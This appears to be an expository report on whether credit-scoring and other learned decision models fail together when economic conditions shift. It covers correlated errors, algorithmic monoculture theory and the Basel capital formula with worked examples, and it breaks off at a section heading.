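# Do learned decision systems fail together when conditions change? Evidence from lending, trading and machine learning

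## What a regime shift is, and what it means to fail together

A learned decision system is a model fitted to past data whose output decides, or largely decides, an action such as granting a loan. Lenders have used such systems for decades, and traders and other firms now rely on them too. All are built on the assumption that new cases will resemble old ones. A recession can break that assumption for many firms at once, and regulators worry that the firms' models will then fail together.

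Suppose four lenders in one country score the same pool of applicants for personal loans. Each has its own model, fitted to loans from eight years of growth, when few borrowers lost their jobs. Then a recession begins. All four models give one applicant a 3% chance of default, but her chance is now 7%. Whichever lender she borrows from charges an interest rate that covers only the 3% risk. Thousands of others borrow on the same terms, and a year or two later all four lenders report losses. The same recession could have caused these losses in quite different ways at each lender, even though they look like one failure repeated four times.

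### How a default model works

To predict default, a lender fits a model to records of past loans. Each record holds features known at the time of application and a label that marks whether the borrower later defaulted. Fitting the model means choosing its weights so that the predicted probabilities agree as closely as possible with the labels. A typical data set, used in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020), covers 196,587 credit card customers of a large financial company. It has ten features for each customer, including a credit bureau score, balances on existing accounts and the number of recent credit inquiries. The label marks whether the customer defaulted within nine months of opening the account, and only 3,536 customers (1.8%) did.

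The fitted model turns a new applicant's features into a probability. Banks commonly use the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. A lender can use this number to rank applicants, refuse everyone above a cut-off, or set the interest rate. A model can still rank applicants correctly when its probabilities are wrong, but setting interest rates requires accurate probabilities. Labels exist only for loans that a lender granted, so a change in lending policy changes the data the next model learns from.

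The features in such a model are hard information, verifiable data such as a credit score. A loan officer may also have soft information, which is difficult to document or pass on, such as a sense that a shop owner's main customer is in trouble. The officer can act on it through an override, departing from the model's output in a single case. Managers can apply an overlay, a manual adjustment for a whole portfolio, for instance by doubling the predicted default rate of every restaurant when a lockdown begins.

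### How the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is used on. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, distinguish changes in the features, in the overall rate of the outcome, and in the link between the features and the outcome. They add that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three.

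The mix of applicants changes when, for example, a lender whose model was trained on people consolidating their debts starts lending to people paying off credit cards. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, using 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US online lending platform. Of the debt consolidators, 16.4% defaulted, compared with 13.2% of the credit card borrowers. Models fitted to the debt consolidators ranked the credit card borrowers by risk about as well as they ranked debt consolidators.

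The same study has an example of a change in the overall default rate. Shoeibi and colleagues fitted three types of model to the 2013 loans, which had a default rate of 15.6%, and tested them on loans from 2016, which had a rate of 23.3%. All three types ranked borrowers as well as before, but their predicted default probabilities were off by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Applying the same correction to every borrower removed between 64% and 93% of that error.

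Bayes' theorem explains the pattern if the share of defaulters rises but defaulters and non-defaulters each look the same as before. Every applicant's odds of default then rise by the same factor, which is about 1.64 when the default rate goes from 15.6% to 23.3%. An applicant with a 10% chance of default moves to about 15%, and the ranking of applicants stays the same. The cause of the rise at LendingClub is less clear. The public data contain only loans whose outcome was already settled, so the 2016 group may include too many loans that ended early because the borrower defaulted. Shoeibi and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real change in borrowers.

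The link between features and default changes when people with the same features become more or less risky, by a factor that differs between groups. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names sudden changes in the economy or in loan policy as the usual cause. In a recession, for example, a salary from a hotel may become a much weaker sign that a borrower will repay than the same salary from a hospital. Scaling every predicted risk by the same factor would not fix this, because it would leave borrowers ranked in the wrong order.

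### Why a regime shift is harder than ordinary drift

A regime shift is a lasting distribution shift that affects many decision-makers at once, such as a recession or a change in lenders' incentives. Most distribution shifts are slow or local, as when wages rise gradually or one lender enters a new market, and refitting the model on recent loans is often enough to handle them.

Monthly credit records from Brazil show ordinary drift, followed by a change in late payment when the pandemic began. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the data shifted between August 2019 and May 2020, and split the total into parts. The features drifted from the start, as people's use of credit changed with prices, interest rates and holidays. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic months, changes in the rate of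 late payment and in its link to the features made up a larger share of the total. Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that relief measures, such as longer payment periods and lower interest rates, caused this. If so, part of the shift came from the response to the crisis, which no model fitted to earlier data could have captured.

A lender needs labels to refit its model. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), these take 12 to 36 months to arrive in credit scoring, against 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. The credit card study gives an idea of how much this delay matters. It fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network to data from 2003 to 2005, set alarm limits on data from 2006, and then ran two alarms from January 2007 to August 2008. One alarm tracked the models' error rate, and the other tracked the direction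 in which refitting on each new account would push the model's weights. While the old link holds, these pushes cancel out on average, so a lasting push in one direction means that the link has changed.

The error-rate alarm did not sound consistently until about January 2008, after the stock market had begun to fall. The alarm based on the weights sounded from about March 2007, and further analysis showed that applicants with identical features had become more likely to default. Results for the two types of model were very similar. The study examined only one company, in hindsight. Even the better alarm relied on old data, because an account without a default entered the data only nine months after it was opened, so many of the accounts behind the March 2007 signal dated from the middle of 2006.

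Crises are also scarce. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database in which the typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, is in a systemic financial crisis one year out of 43. Ten years of loan records will therefore usually contain no crisis. More loans do not help much, because a million loans from one recession are still only one example of a recession. Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that the underlying weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing, recur, but the details differ each time. Before 2008, the detail that mattered was the packaging of subprime mortgages into complex securities, and the authorities understood its importance only afterwards.

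### Three meanings of failing together

Correlated errors are errors that different models make on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. The four lenders have correlated errors if, for example, their models all give heavy weight to a long record of punctual payment and approve the same people, who then lose their jobs and default. One likely source is monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models built from the same parts. Monoculture is older than AI. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the EU's financial stability watchdog, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) note that four providers of risk management systems hold more than half of that market, and that risk managers learned the same theory from the same textbooks. Models that lenders build separately can also share errors, because their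 data cover the same years of growth.

Joint reaction means many systems taking the same action at once, whether or not their predictions are right. Suppose the four lenders refit their models in time, correctly forecast that defaults will double, and each tighten their cut-off. An applicant whom one lender rejects can now no longer borrow from the other three, and some businesses fail because they can't get a loan they could have repaid. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, trace this behaviour to incentives: when a bank expects a crisis, it wants to sell before the others do, because the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. They expect AI to make this worse, since firms with similar information and similar systems are more likely to act in the same way. Their argument is plausible, but it is based on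 theory rather than measurement.

Firms can also retreat together for reasons that have nothing to do with their models. Banks use short-term deposits to finance long-term loans, and a run on one bank can quickly spread to others. A lender that has lost its funding turns away both good and bad applicants, whatever its model predicts. VoxEU's *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* describes a related change, in which banks suddenly switch from pursuing profit to trying to survive, so statistics from normal times no longer describe their behaviour.

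These cases look much the same from the outside, because in each one lending collapses or losses mount at several firms within a few months. Researchers need different records to identify each case. To find correlated errors, they need several models' predictions for the same applicants and the outcomes that followed. If the firms reacted jointly, the records should contain forecasts that proved accurate and decisions that moved with them. If lost funding is the cause, lending should fall most at the firms that lost the most funding, including firms that use no model, and lending should diverge between two lenders with the same model but different funding.

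Gardner and colleagues tested 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, chosen because standard models lose accuracy on them. On home equity loans, accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points when the test borrowers came from a different risk band. Across all the tasks, accuracy on familiar data and the change in the outcome rate together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy after a shift. Switching to another type of model therefore did little to prevent the loss. But similar falls in accuracy are not enough to show correlated errors, because two lenders' models can each lose ten points of accuracy by making mistakes about entirely different people.

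This is why independence is the baseline. If two models each misjudge 10% of applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge the same 1% of applicants. A joint rate of 5% would be evidence that they share some source of error. But the baseline changes with the models' error rates. If a recession doubles each model's error rate to 20%, the joint rate under independence rises from 1% to 4%, even though the models are no more alike than before.

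### Capital rules and the economic cycle

Banks' models also affect how much a bank may lend, through its capital requirement, which is the share of a loan that it must fund with shareholders' money to absorb losses. International rules, set by a committee of supervisors hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, offer two ways to calculate this requirement. In the standardised approach, regulators set the risk weights, which determine how much capital each kind of loan needs. In the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval puts its own model's risk estimates into a formula set by the rules. BIS's *Overview of the revised credit risk framework* explains that a bank on the "foundation" version estimates only the PD, while a bank on the "advanced" version also estimates how much a borrower will owe at default and how much of that the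 bank will lose.

A bank with $8 million of capital and an average requirement of 8% can carry $100 million of loans. If a recession raises its PDs, and this lifts the requirement to 10%, the same capital supports only $80 million. If losses have also used up $1 million of the capital, the rest supports $70 million, and the bank must raise money from shareholders at a bad time or cut its lending. Economists call this effect procyclical because it amplifies the economic cycle. When many banks are in this position, the rule can make them react together even if every PD is correct. Under the standardised approach, the risk weights do not depend on the bank's own forecasts, although losses still reduce its capital.

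### Lending as a source of evidence

Few fields have used learned decision systems for as long as lending, or kept such good records of the results. In 1992, Jonathan Crook, Lyn Thomas and Robert Hamilton published a paper on how credit scorecards degrade over the business cycle. Lenders record when each borrower defaults, so checking a model's predictions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. There have been several downturns since 1992, with quite different causes. Lenders also differ in their models, their funding and the rules they face, so researchers can compare them within a single crisis.

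The analogy between credit models and newer AI systems is weaker in some places. Capital rules bind banks but have no counterpart in most other uses of AI, so when banks retreat together, researchers may attribute an effect of the rules to the models. Credit models, such as a logistic regression with ten features, are also much simpler than large general-purpose models, and it is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. Lenders that buy scores from the same credit bureaus may be unusually alike. But Cecchetti and colleagues report that thousands of companies now use AI models that trace back to a very small number of providers, and lenders may never have shared older credit models to that degree.

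Speed is the largest difference. A loan decision can take days and its outcome takes months, so someone has time to notice a problem and step in. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that AI could compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the sudden crashes caused by fast trading algorithms have so far done little lasting damage, because prices soon recovered. Loan records are therefore useful evidence on whether models share mistakes, but automated trading provides better evidence on how quickly a joint reaction can spread.

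## Theory of shared errors

Adding models to a group reduces the group's average error only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. This matters to anyone exposed to many models at once, such as an investor who owns equal shares in ten lenders or a regulator responsible for all of them.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose that the errors of N models each have variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter. Any two models' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Their covariance is then r·s². The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so:

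variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

With s² = 1, r = 0.5 and N = 10, the variance is 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.10. With ten thousand models and the same correlation, it would still be just above 0.50.

We can treat each model's error as the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance r·s², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging tends to cancel the separate parts, but the shared part is the same in every error, so all of it remains in the average. Averaging ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces variance less than averaging two models with independent errors. These variances also measure only scatter around the mean error. If a recession makes every model understate default risk by four percentage points, the average understates it by four points too.

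### How a shift alone creates correlation

Models can make correlated errors even if their builders shared nothing. Suppose ten lenders score the same applicants with separately built models. Each model misjudges about 7.4% of applicants in normal conditions and 60% in shifted conditions, which hold 5% of the time. Within each set of conditions, the models' mistakes are unrelated. Each model's overall error rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 7.4%, or about 10%.

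If ten models each had a 10% error rate and erred independently, at least five would misjudge the same applicant 0.16% of the time. In the example, this happens 83.4% of the time in the shifted regime and 0.04% of the time in the normal one. Weighted by how often each regime holds, the overall rate is 4.2%, about 26 times the rate under independence.

The correlation between the errors of any two of these models is only about 0.15, but two given models misjudge the same applicant 2.3% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The correlation appears only when the data include both regimes, so an auditor who checked only the normal period would find none. A lender or regulator planning ahead also has to allow for both regimes, since neither knows which will hold next.

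### Eckhardt and Lee's model of software versions

Two researchers at NASA worked out the general rule for software. Engineers hoped to make critical systems such as flight control safer by having several teams write the same program independently and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when such versions would fail independently. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is:

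average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Versions would fail independently only if the variance were zero, meaning that every input was equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Some inputs are hard for nearly everyone, and versions fail together on those even if the teams worked separately.

In the lending example, the regime takes the place of the input. θ is 0.60 in the shifted regime and 0.074 otherwise, and its variance is about 0.013. Adding this variance to the 0.01 expected under independence gives 0.023, the 2.3% reported above. This variance is also the r·s² term that averaging cannot remove.

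Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of voting even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the rest each cause between 1% and 10% of versions to fail. Majority voting among five versions then cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. They had to assume these percentages because hardly any measurements existed at the time.

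Adding versions to a majority vote also helps only up to a point. An extra pair makes the vote more reliable on inputs that fewer than half of all versions get wrong, but less reliable on inputs that more than half get wrong. If a lender took a majority vote of models like those in the example, its overall error rate would fall from 10% with one model to 4.7% with three and 3.6% with seven. It would then rise towards 5% as more models were added, because a very large panel is almost always right in normal times and almost always wrong in the shifted regime. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's own examples, the error rate also falls and then rises, and is also lowest with seven versions.

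Their model assumes that all the teams choose their methods freely. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to teams that must use different methods, and showed that different design decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour. In the extended model, each method has its own θ. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For lenders, this suggests that deliberately choosing different approaches may reduce shared failures more than having many separate teams.

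### Where correlation comes from

Lenders' models can share errors for several reasons, and diversity does not help equally with all of them.

| Source | Example | Can diversity remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | Every lender fits its model to loans from the same years of growth | Only if someone has data from other conditions |
| Same features | Every model relies on the same credit bureau score | Yes, if other information also predicts default |
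| Same objective | Every model predicts default within a year and ignores later defaults | Yes, if lenders are free to choose another target |
| Same vendor | One faulty update reaches every client | Yes, for the vendor's own mistakes, but rival vendors may use the same data |
| Inherently hard cases | A borrower loses her job in a way that no available record could foretell | No |

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) formalizes the limits of training several models on the same data. Some of a model's mistakes come from random choices during training, and another training run on the same data may avoid them. Others come from gaps in the data, which affect every model trained on them. Suppose that one borrower in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group who reliably repay. A random sample of 1,000 loans has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case every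 model trained on it may reject the whole group. Training more models on that sample would not help, but increasing the sample to 5,000 loans reduces the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

A new regime is harder to handle, because even a larger sample from the same years contains no data from it. Real models also differ from the theory in how much their errors overlap. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that shared training data usually increased joint failures, but its results for models built on a shared base model were mixed.

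### A better shared ranking can make decisions worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared model can lower the total quality of decisions even without a shock. Critics of monoculture often compare it to planting a single crop, which does well until a new disease arrives, and so expect a shared model to do well as long as conditions stay the same.

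In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can use its own ranking, which is independent of its rival's, or a more accurate ranking from a vendor, which is identical for every firm that buys it.

Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary, and all that matters is whether a firm hires the excellent one. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.45 for the vendor's, so the vendor makes fewer mistakes.

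If both firms use their own rankings, the firm that picks first hires the excellent applicant 57.1% of the time and the second firm hires her 31.3% of the time, or 88.4% in total. If both buy the vendor's ranking, the figures are 60.5% and 27.2%, or 87.7% in total. The vendor's ranking is better for the firm that picks first. But when that ranking misses her, the second firm gets the next name on the same list, whereas with a separate ranking it would have assessed her afresh.

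Neither firm would gain by being the only one to go back to its own ranking. If its rival uses the vendor's ranking, a firm hires her 43.9% of the time with the vendor's ranking and 43.0% with its own. If the rival uses its own ranking, the figures are 46.5% and 44.2%. Buying the vendor's ranking is better in both cases, so both firms buy it and end up slightly worse off, at 43.9%, than the 44.2% they would get if neither had.

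Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on either list must be better on average than the next one on the same list.
- The firm that picks last must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates when the ranking comes from true quality plus normally distributed noise. They can fail in other models, and in Plackett–Luce, a standard model of choice, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

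The losses in their examples are small. The loss is about 4% in one case with normally distributed noise, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later proved more generally that when firms choose their rankings selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is at least as likely to order two candidates correctly as incorrectly.

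A regime shift could break both assumptions. A borrower who defaults has negative value to a lender, and after a shift a model may rank some groups of borrowers in the wrong order more often than in the right one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the guarantee falls from half of the best total to a fifth. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, although they call their example of this unrealistic.

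### The case that monoculture is less harmful than it seems

Raghavan has since defended monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, written with the philosopher Brian Hedden (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They compare monoculture with polyculture, in which firms use different algorithms. They concentrate on hiring and consider objections about exclusion, agency and information.

The best-known objection to a single shared algorithm is that it could shut the same person out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. Even with a shared algorithm, a person rejected by one firm could still be hired by the next, because the first firm's top choice is no longer available.

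Critics also worry that a whole social group could lose out. One algorithm is more likely to put a group at the bottom of its list than 90 algorithms are to all do so. But under polyculture, a person can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. For example, someone whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan show that if nothing is known about the algorithms, any given ten people are as likely to be left out under monoculture as under polyculture. They accept that polyculture is safer if every algorithm is known to be extremely biased against some group, but monoculture is safer if none is. Monoculture may also make bias easier to find, since there is only one ranking to inspect.

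Hedden and Raghavan address the concern that monoculture would exclude the same people year after year. They argue that a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, and that polyculture can be just as rigid. For example, if one firm ranks three people A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the first hires A and the second hires C. If both rankings are reversed the next year, B still has no job.

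They also do not accept that fairness requires giving everyone some chance. Applicants differ in merit, and if the fair chances for two people were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin. Successful applicants may gain from monoculture, because someone who gets one offer tends to get them all and can choose among them. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) partly supports this, finding that more correlated rankings lead to more efficient outcomes for applicants, but that inequality can rise if the correlation differs between groups.

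One objection about agency is that a single algorithm might leave a rejected applicant no way to do better elsewhere. The opposite objection is that it might give everyone one target to game. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an algorithm can reward real improvement, and that the chance to apply widely mostly helps people with time and money. Applicants can also game a single firm's algorithm under polyculture. If a shared algorithm averaged many different scores, a trick that raised only one of them would achieve little.

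They take the objections about information more seriously. Independent algorithms together contain more information than one algorithm of the same quality, so polyculture should lead to better choices. They reply that real algorithms often use the same data, so they are not independent, and that firms have a reason to look for new information if their rivals all rely on one source. Their main reply is that a monoculture could use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates, in which each firm estimated each candidate's quality with its own random error. A shared ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates led to the best choices, followed closely by polyculture, with an ordinary shared algorithm further behind.

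Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection concerns exploration, because an algorithm that always picks the option that looks best may underrate another indefinitely. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that learn only from their own choices are more likely to reveal the better of two options than one group that shares everything, because each has its own chance to escape early bad luck. This matters less in hiring, because firms can't all employ the same person and so have to try others. Even so, polyculture beat an ordinary shared algorithm in their simulation of repeated hiring. An ensemble made better choices than either and revealed the best candidates about as well as polyculture, but they concede that building one may be impractical because someone would have to collect every hiring manager's judgment.

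### Does the ensemble reply survive a regime shift?

The noise in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulation is independent between firms, which is the best case for an ensemble. With ten firms, averaging reduces the variance of the noise from 0.25 to 0.025. If the noise had a correlation of 0.5 between firms, averaging would reduce the variance only to 0.1375, by the formula above.

In the two-regime example, suppose the ten lenders replace their individual models with an ensemble of all ten, which misjudges an applicant whenever at least five of the models do.

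| Arrangement | Error rate in normal times | Error rate in the shifted regime | Overall error rate | All ten lenders misjudge the same applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 7.4% | 60% | 10% | 0.03% |
| One ordinary shared model | 7.4% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| One shared ensemble | 0.04% | 83% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Hedden and Raghavan are right that the ensemble beats separate models on average. It removes the errors that differ between models but keeps the ones they share. About 99% of its mistakes fall in the shifted regime, where it does worse than a typical single model and every lender makes the same mistake.

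How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Ten separate models do well at keeping credit open to sound applicants in a shift, because each applicant needs only one lender to judge her correctly. But separate models can also cost lenders money. If a bad risk applies to all ten lenders, at least one will misjudge him 53% of the time even in normal conditions, compared with 0.04% for the ensemble.

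An ensemble could do better if one of its models had learned from an earlier recession. But if whoever sets the models' weights uses accuracy in recent years of growth, they may give very little weight to the one model that would be useful in a recession. Under polyculture, the lender that owns this model can act on it alone. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single system could also copy any polyculture exactly, but in lending it would have to give each lender a different decision. That would preserve the diversity only because the lenders would no longer follow a common score.

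### Jobs and loans

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that lending resembles hiring, because creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This may be true in an ordinary year, but in a downturn the total can shrink, because losses and higher capital requirements can force banks to lend less. A lender can also refuse everyone above a cut-off and keep the money in government bonds.

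Their claim that both systems exclude the same number of people therefore may not carry over to lending. They acknowledge that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work under polyculture, but they set this case aside because it assumes that polyculture creates more jobs. It is quite natural to assume that polyculture leads to more loans. If a shared model overstates the risk of restaurants, no restaurant gets a loan and total lending falls. With separate models, some restaurants would probably find a lender. The argument that each group is equally likely to lose out also relies on a fixed number of places. Their replies about agency do not rely on it, and neither does the finding that an ensemble is more accurate when errors are independent.

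The argument about exploration changes most when it is applied to lending instead of hiring. A firm with a vacancy has to hire someone, so it learns about people further down its list. A lender doesn't have to lend, and it doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. If every lender follows the same model and refuses restaurants, none of them will see when restaurants become safe to lend to again. Hedden and Raghavan say that where nothing forces decision-makers to try different options, their theorem is a strong reason to prefer polyculture. Lending in a downturn is closer to that case than hiring is, if some lenders still have the funding and capital to act on a different forecast.

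## The Basel debate over banks' own risk models

A bank whose forecast differs from its rivals' can act on it only if it has enough capital. At most of the world's largest banks, required capital depends partly on the bank's own risk models. Before these capital rules took effect, economists warned that the rules could make many banks cut credit at once.

### Why regulators accepted banks' own models

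The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few classes and gave each class one risk weight. Every corporate loan had a weight of 100%, which meant that a bank needed capital worth 8% of the loan. As Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel explain in *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2013), this gave banks a reason to hold the riskiest assets in each class, which paid the most interest but needed no extra capital.

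Suppose a bank can lend $10 million either to a food company with a 0.1% chance of default within a year or to a property developer with a 5% chance. The 1988 rules required $800,000 of capital for either loan, though the developer would pay far more interest. The formula that replaced those rules for banks with approved models requires about $240,000 for the food company's loan and about $1.2 million for the developer's. The old and new rules require the same capital when the chance of default within a year is about 1.3%.

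The committee introduced the new formula in Basel II, published as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004). The IRB approach used the detailed records that banks already had on their borrowers. In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) agreed that capital ratios more sensitive to risk would help to fix one of the main defects of the 1988 agreement, but they objected to how the proposal measured risk and to what banks would do in response.

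### The capital formula for a corporate loan

Banks expect some loans to fail every year, and they cover these expected losses with interest income and provisions, which are sums set aside in advance. Capital is for losses beyond that. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how the formula estimates the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, and then subtracts the expected loss. As a share of the loan, the capital requirement K is:

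K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

- PD is the probability of default within a year.
- LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.
- N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a score into a probability. G is its inverse. G(0.999), about 3.09, represents the one-in-a-thousand year.
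- R is the correlation between the values of different borrowers' assets. For a company with annual sales of at least €50 million, it is almost exactly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest.
- M is the loan's maturity in years, and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)² sets how much maturity matters. Long loans need more capital because the borrower has more time to deteriorate.

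The term inside N comes from a simple model of default. Each company's assets change in value by √R × Z + √(1 − R) × e, where Z is the state of the economy and e is the company's own luck, both with a standard normal distribution. The company defaults if this change falls below G(PD), a threshold chosen so that the average default rate is PD. The N term is the probability that the company defaults in the one-in-a-thousand year, when Z is −3.09.

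The formula has a single common risk factor, Z, with no separate factors for house prices, oil or tourism. The Basel Committee wanted each loan's capital requirement to depend only on that loan, so that banks could add the requirements up. Essentially only models with one common factor allow this. These models also assume that the bank has many small loans, so that the borrowers' individual luck averages out. The formula therefore requires no more capital per loan from a bank that lends only to hotels than from one that lends to every industry. Supervisors have to deal with such concentrations separately.

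Here is the calculation for two loans, each with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years:

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 16.4% |
| Default probability in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 19.0% |
| Loss in that year | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Loss in that year minus expected loss | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Maturity multiplier | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Capital requirement K | 7.39% | 9.19% |
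| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92% | 115% |

Doubling the PD raises the requirement by 24%. R falls as PD rises, which limits the increase. With R fixed at 19.3%, the requirement for the second loan would be 10.7%. The Basel Committee justified the falling correlation with supervisors' data and the argument that weak companies tend to fail for reasons specific to them.

Banks use their own models to make estimates, but they all put those estimates into the same formula with the same correlations. If those correlations are too low, every bank on the IRB approach is short of capital at once, however different their models are. With a true correlation of 30%, for example, the loan with a PD of 1% would have a 22% chance of default in the one-in-a-thousand year, instead of the formula's 14%.

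### What happens when a bank cannot raise equity

A bank with $100 million of these loans, all with a PD of 1%, must hold $7.39 million of capital. If it holds exactly that amount and 2% of its borrowers default in a recession, when it had provided for 1%, the extra losses reduce its capital by $0.45 million to $6.94 million. The PD of the remaining borrowers also rises to 2%, so that capital now supports only $75.5 million of loans.

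New borrowers bear most of the cut, because a bank can't usually call in a loan early. Suppose $40 million of loans fall due that year. After the defaults, $58 million of older loans remain, so the bank can make only $17.5 million of new loans, less than half of what it would need to replace the loans that were repaid. With a flat requirement of 8% and the same losses, a bank that started with $8 million of capital could still make about $36 million of new loans.

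This joint reaction requires no mistake in any model, and it becomes stronger as the models get better at noticing a recession.

The example depends on the bank being unable or unwilling to sell new shares. Kashyap and Stein (2004), in *Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards*, cite evidence that bank capital runs short in bad times. In the recession of 1990–91, the New England banks that lost the most capital also cut lending the most, and a fall in demand for loans did not plausibly explain the difference. Some decline in lending is efficient, because fewer good projects need loans in a recession, but Kashyap and Stein worry that lending falls further than the supply of good projects.

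### Point-in-time and through-the-cycle ratings

How much capital requirements move also depends on how a bank defines probability of default (PD). A point-in-time rating estimates the risk of default over the coming year under current conditions. A through-the-cycle rating is meant to exclude the effect of the current state of the economy, for instance by averaging over good and bad years or by estimating how the borrower would cope in a fixed downturn scenario.

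Suppose that a group of borrowers has a 1% default rate in four years out of five and 2% in the fifth, a recession year. Under a perfectly accurate point-in-time model, the capital requirement moves between 7.4% and 9.2%. A through-the-cycle model keeps the estimated default probability at the 1.2% average and the requirement at about 7.9%, so the recession creates no sudden need for capital beyond covering the bank's losses. But the bank's published ratings would not change even though its borrowers had become twice as likely to default. A loan officer who used the average to set interest rates would also charge too little in a recession and too much in a boom.

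Point-in-time and through-the-cycle ratings risk different kinds of joint failure. Point-in-time ratings encourage banks to react together. Through-the-cycle ratings reduce that risk, but they all understate current risk in the same recession, so their errors are correlated by design. They also depend on the long-run average default rate, which is hard to estimate from ten years of data without a crisis. If a regime shift has permanently raised the default rate to 2%, the average of 1.2% is out of date.

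In practice, ratings often fall between the two types. Kashyap and Stein compared ratings from the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), which aims to rate through the cycle, with a model from the firm KMV, which infers default risk at a point in time using a method from option pricing. They took companies that were not in default in 1998, put each one's PD into the Basel formula and tracked the capital requirement until 2002, a period that included a marked slowdown in the US and Europe. For companies that were investment-grade at the start, the average requirement rose by 44% with S&P ratings and by 83% with the KMV model. Even the 44% rise is large for ratings that are meant to be through-the-cycle. The two samples contained different companies, which limits the comparison.

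Capital requirements can swing most in percentage terms for safe borrowers, because their credit quality has the most room to worsen. In the formula, a rise in the probability of default from 0.05% to 0.1% increases the requirement by about half. For riskier companies in the KMV sample, the average requirement rose by only 3%, because it was already almost 16%. A bank that had chosen safe borrowers could therefore face a larger proportional increase than one that had chosen riskier ones.

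### The warning that common models make banks act alike

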